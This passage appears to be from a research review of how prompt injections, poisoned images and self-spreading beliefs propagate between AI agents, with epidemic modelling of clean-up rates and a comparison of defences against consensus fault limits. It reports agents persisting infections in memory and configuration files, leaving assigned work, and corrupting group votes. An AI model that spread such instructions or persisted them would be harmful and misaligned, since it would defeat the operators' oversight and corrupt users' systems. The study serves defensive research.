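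Ideas can also survive a reset. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs and goals that spread because each agent that adopts them tries to persuade others. In one setting, agents exchanged messages briefly and lost all context between sessions. The ideas still spread because infected agents wrote them into their memory and configuration files.

Even after a perfect reset of every agent, the agents can be reinfected if the infection persists outside them. Wu and colleagues audited tools for testing agents and found shared accounts and workspaces that could carry a plan from one run to another, even when the runs did not overlap in time. An operator therefore has to clean both the agents and whatever they share.

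There is little evidence that agents correct themselves. In Wu and colleagues' handoff tests, between 5 and 60 per cent of cases ended without harm, depending on the model. But these cases include refusals, failed attempts, timeouts and unfinished answers, and Wu and colleagues warn against counting them as recoveries.

*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides one weak sign of self-correction. In its experiments, groups of agents worked on tasks for three rounds while attackers controlled some members and tried to mislead the rest. Without a defence, the share of misbehaving agents rose between the first and third rounds in nine of ten combinations of attack and model. In the tenth, an attack through tools on Qwen3-235B, the share fell from 17.7 to 14.3 per cent. This is a net change, so it doesn't show how many agents recovered.

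### How fast an operator would have to work

Since agents rarely recover by themselves, the infected share depends mainly on clean-up. *AgentWorm*'s projection for 40,000 agents first assumes that operators clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle of contacts, and then tries 50 per cent. Suppose an infected agent contacts k others per cycle, each contact succeeds with probability p, and the operator cleans a fraction g of infected agents per cycle. The endemic share is then

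1 + ln(1 − g)/ln(1 + kp).

With five contacts, kp is 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models, and 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5, the least resistant. If the operator cleans half of the infected agents per cycle, the endemic share is 37 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 and 58 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5, both above one third.

Setting the endemic share to one third and solving for g gives the clean-up that a consensus protocol needs:

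g > 1 − (1 + kp)^(−2/3).

That is 52 per cent per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and 67 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5. For the infection to die out, g must exceed kp/(1 + kp), which is 67 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 and 81 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5.

The researchers' conclusion that frequent clean-up cannot prevent a large outbreak by itself holds at five contacts per cycle and 50 per cent clean-up, but not in general. At the average success rate of 63 per cent, the same clean-up gives an endemic share of 35 per cent with three contacts per cycle and 15 per cent with two, and the infection dies out with one.

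The formula assumes that clean-up happens throughout the cycle, so the operator cleans some agents before they have made all their contacts. If clean-up always came one full cycle after infection, each infected Kimi-K2.5 agent would make five contacts and infect two others, so R0 would be 2 even if the operator never missed an agent.

A limit on contacts avoids this problem. To keep R0 below 1.5, an infected agent must contact fewer than 3.75 others on average before it is cleaned up if the agents run on Kimi-K2.5, and fewer than 1.8 if they run on MiniMax-M2.5. If an agent contacts another every five minutes, the operator has about 19 minutes to clean it up with Kimi-K2.5 and 9 with MiniMax-M2.5. A person who reads the logs once a day would be far too slow, so the clean-up would have to be automatic.

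### Automatic clean-up

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* tested automatic clean-up on agents with image albums. Before each chat, an agent simulates several future chats in which it plays different personalities. If the agent is infected, the personalities tend to pick the same image and say similar things, whereas a clean agent's choices and answers vary. If an infected agent's answers have changed sharply since the last check, the infection is probably recent, and the program returns the album to its earlier state. Otherwise, it divides the album in two, tests the parts, and repeats this until it finds the harmful image.

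In groups of 128, the defence kept the share of agents ever infected to about 5.5 per cent, or seven agents, compared with over 95 per cent without it. If the seven include the four initial carriers, those four led to at most three more infections. In an outbreak that dies out, the average number of agents infected per initial carrier, including the carrier, is 1/(1 − R0), so under that assumption R0 is about 0.4. The group would stay within a one-third limit even counting every agent ever infected.

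But the defence has to run on every agent, and simulating several chats before each real one must take extra computation. It also relies on detecting the repetitiveness that this kind of image causes, so it might miss an instruction that changed an agent's vote but left its conversations varied.

*Cowpox* needs far fewer defended agents. In its main runs, 4 of 128 agents checked their own replies for harmful content. When one of them found any, it made a "cure", an altered image that the retrieval program ranks above the harmful one but that leads to normal answers. The cure spreads between agents as the harmful image does. *Cowpox* proves that the cure eventually displaces the harmful image if it converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones.

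The cure ended the outbreaks, but too late for a consensus protocol. Across eight runs, 51 to 64 per cent of agents were misbehaving in round 32 and at most about 3 per cent in round 50. Without the cure, 94 to 99 per cent were misbehaving in round 50. With it, the share of misbehaving agents peaked at between 55 and 78 per cent, and by round 32, 84 to 92 per cent of agents had been infected at some point.

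The cure starts late because a defended agent can't produce it until the harmful image reaches that agent. If agents catch the image in random order, an average of about 26 of the 128 are infected by the time it reaches the first of four defended agents. The cure must then catch up from a single carrier. With 16 defended agents, the average falls to about eight, and the peak infected share in the experiment fell to roughly 40 per cent, still above one third.

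*Cowpox* also tests an attacker who captures the cure and builds a new harmful image from it. The second outbreak peaked much lower because some agents were still immune. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* objects that the cure only suppresses the infection. Cured agents keep choosing the same one or two images, which *Cowpox* acknowledges as a limitation. A cured agent can still follow a voting protocol, but agents that all discuss the same picture are less likely to reach independent judgements.

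Automatic clean-up can also reduce the number of faults a group can tolerate, because false alarms take clean agents offline. In *Cowpox*'s test of its detector over three turns, false alarms made up 7.9 per cent of all test cases, so the rate among harmless cases was at least that high. If an operator used this detector to trigger resets in a group of 100, checking all the agents at once would take about eight clean ones offline. By Sousa's condition of 3f + 2k + 1 members, the group could then tolerate at most 27 faults instead of 33.

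*INFA-Guard* works on groups of agents that exchange text. A trained classifier uses the pattern of messages to label each agent as an attacker, infected or clean. The system replaces attackers with copies of a clean agent and has a language model rewrite the replies of infected ones. Rewriting helps recovery and also lowers transmission, because other agents read only the corrected reply.

After three rounds without a defence, more than a third of agents were misbehaving in seven of the ten combinations of attack and model.

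| Attack and model | Misbehaving, no defence | Misbehaving, with *INFA-Guard* |
|---|---|---|
| False arguments, common-sense questions, Qwen3-235B | 79% | 13% |
| Tools, GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 2% |
| False arguments, common-sense questions, GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 23% |
| Poisoned memory, GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 6% |

With the defence, the share was below a third in all ten, and the highest was the 23 per cent in the table. The defence increased the amount of text the models processed by only 7 to 9 per cent. It also worked without retraining in groups of 20, where it cut the share from 21 per cent to about 9, and in groups of 50, where it cut the share from 17 per cent to about 9.

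These averages do not show that each group stayed within its limit. In the case with 23 per cent misbehaving, the majority also answered 23 per cent of the questions wrongly. The two figures also matched on the other two sets of questions for GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the agents were usually all right or all wrong together. The count includes ordinary mistakes, so some of the errors may be unrelated to the attack. But if every wrong agent counts as faulty, the group exceeded its limit on nearly a quarter of the questions. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many infected agents recover in each round, so their results give no value for γ.

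### Defences that lower transmission

Isolation had the largest effect on transmission. The sandbox that stopped every infection in *AgentWorm* also acts as recovery, because it discards the harmful change when the session ends. Cutting the network instead removes contacts. When Wu and colleagues switched off a test container's network, the container could no longer read another run's data but could still execute its own commands. A consensus group can't cut off all contact, because its members have to exchange messages.

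Other defences keep the channel open but are meant to make each message less infectious. Lee and Tiwari attach a marker to each agent's reply so that the next agent can tell it from a user's instruction. The creators of Morris II, the email worm, built a filter that compares each new email with the earlier ones in its chain, according to *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). Such a filter should catch text that copies itself exactly, but it might miss the direct messages in *AgentWorm*, whose wording changed at each handoff.

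A written warning worked very well in one experiment and only moderately in another. In the first, Papadopoulos and colleagues had six agents share a coding project. One agent had standing instructions that contained a belief and a drive to spread it, and it could only send direct messages. Beforehand, the researchers had a language model rewrite the beliefs over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. An agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the belief after 30 turns. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas still made the other agents almost completely immune.

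The strictest written rule in *AgentWorm* lowered the success rate only from 65 to 37 per cent. With five contacts per cycle, this would reduce the proportion of infected agents that must be cleaned up each cycle to keep the infected share under one third from 62 to 50 per cent. Add-ons succeeded in 75 per cent of trials with a weaker rule, to treat outside text as data, and in 65 per cent with general advice alone. The weaker rule may have made add-ons more effective, but with 60 trials each the difference could be chance.

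The infections probably differed in how suspicious they looked. A message about the liberation of AI is easy to recognise after a warning, but *AgentWorm*'s instruction resembled routine set-up. The same warning might therefore be much less effective against a well-disguised instruction.

Peigné and co-authors gave agents a false memory instead of a rule. In their experiment, summarised in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), seven agents ran a simulated chemical laboratory, and one compromised agent could lead the others to cause an explosion. The false memory, or "vaccine", was of having safely refused a harmful request. The laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7 per cent of runs without the vaccine, 83.3 per cent with it, and 90.0 per cent when the memory also included warning other agents. These percentages would fit 30 runs per condition, with seven, five and three explosions,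 in which case the improvement could easily be chance.

The vaccines did not visibly reduce cooperation. Agents accepted between 87.1 and 87.6 per cent of unusual but harmless requests in all three conditions. Other defences can reduce cooperation more, and Wu and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that slowing an infection can hinder collaboration. Lost cooperation matters to a consensus protocol because an agent that refuses a legitimate request for its vote has the same effect as one that has crashed.

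### The measurements against the two limits

The table compares the experiments with the two limits on R0, which are 1 for the infection to die out and 1.5 for it to stay below one third of the group. An empty cell means the experiment gives no usable value.

| Experiment | Success per contact | Recovery | Implied R0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, ten images | Nearly 100% | About 20 rounds, calculated | About 10 | Above 1.5 |
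| Gu and colleagues, two images | Nearly 100% | About 4 rounds, calculated | About 2 | Above 1.5 |
| *Cowpox*, with cure | | Cure spreads from 4 agents | | Over one third at the peak, then near zero |
| *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, with clean-up | | Check before each chat | About 0.4 | Below 1 |
| Lee and Tiwari, lasting version | Nearly 100% in small towns | | | Whole town infected |
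| *AgentWorm*, occasional clean-up | 40–84% | 5% per cycle, assumed | 21–32 | Above 1.5 |
| *AgentWorm*, frequent clean-up | 40–84% | 50% per cycle, assumed | 1.6–2.4 | Above 1.5 |
| *AgentWorm*, sandbox | 0% | End of session | 0 | Below 1 |
| Wu and colleagues, handoffs | 40–95% | | | Unknown |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, with warning | Near zero | | Near 0 | Below 1 |
| Microsoft Research, chain of six | 6 of 6 | Action limits ended the run | 1 | At 1 |

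R0 was above 1.5 in every undefended experiment for which it can be calculated, except Microsoft Research's chain. The three defences with an R0 near or below 0.4 were a sandbox, a check before every chat and a written warning. Each worked under the conditions tested, but none of the tests included a vote.

No R0 in the table uses a recovery rate observed in ordinary operation. The two values for *AgentWorm* differ by a factor of 13 because of an assumption about operators, while the choice of model changes R0 by a factor of about 1.5. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many handoffs an agent makes before its reset, so even the order of magnitude of R0 for their handoffs is unknown.

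### Reasons to expect lower rates

Several features of the experiments probably make infection look easier than it would be in practice. One is frequent contact, which the researchers built in or assumed. The clean-up rate required in *AgentWorm*'s projection varies considerably with the assumptions about contacts. In the table below, the lower figure in each range is for Kimi-K2.5 and the higher for MiniMax-M2.5.

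| Contacts per cycle and what counts as success | Clean-up per cycle to stay below one third | Clean-up per cycle to end the infection |
|---|---|---|
| Five, up to three attempts each | 52–67% | 67–81% |
| Five, first attempts only | 39–61% | 52–76% |
| Two, first attempts only | 22–42% | 31–55% |
| Five, counting every agent that passes the instruction on | 59–69% | 73–83% |

Researchers also tune their attacks, as Gu and colleagues did with their image and Papadopoulos and colleagues did with their beliefs. Even the tuned beliefs often failed when the first infected agent could reach only one other agent, because they seldom spread from that second agent to the rest of the team. Agents with no task or identity were more susceptible than agents with work to do, so simulations with idle agents may misrepresent busy teams.

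Stronger models also tended to resist infection. In the coding project, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to a belief in AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such infections are a real but currently limited risk.

Default settings are a weaker reason for optimism. Operators could turn on a sandbox, but *AgentWorm* found none enabled in the public configurations it could read, and at most a handful of 393 published templates included an instruction for agents to protect their own configuration. Of 36 backups of real users' configurations, 29 controlled who could connect to the agent, so their owners had thought about security but had not chosen a setting that would stop the infection. One operator complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day and switched to a weaker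 setting.

### Reasons to expect higher rates

The attacks in these experiments were mostly fixed, whereas a real attacker can adapt. Even with fixed templates, *AgentWorm*'s attack succeeded more often when it could retry, and an attacker who learned from each refusal might do better. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect larger groups of agents to offer more opportunities for infectious variants to evolve, which would also test how well a warning protects agents.

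An operator who counted only the messages that agents send one another would miss routes such as the shared networks, accounts and files that Wu and colleagues found, and so underestimate R0. Agents on the same model also tend to fail together, so a single instruction could push a group of them past the limit on faulty agents even if the average R0 were below 1.5.

Finally, most of the experiments used harmful instructions, which models are trained to refuse. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmless beliefs spread more easily. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted AI supremacy but took up whale welfare and began a project about it instead of their assigned work. An attacker who wants to change a group's decision doesn't need the agents to do anything that looks dangerous. A preference for one of two reasonable proposals might spread as easily as concern for whales, and it would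 be enough to corrupt the vote.
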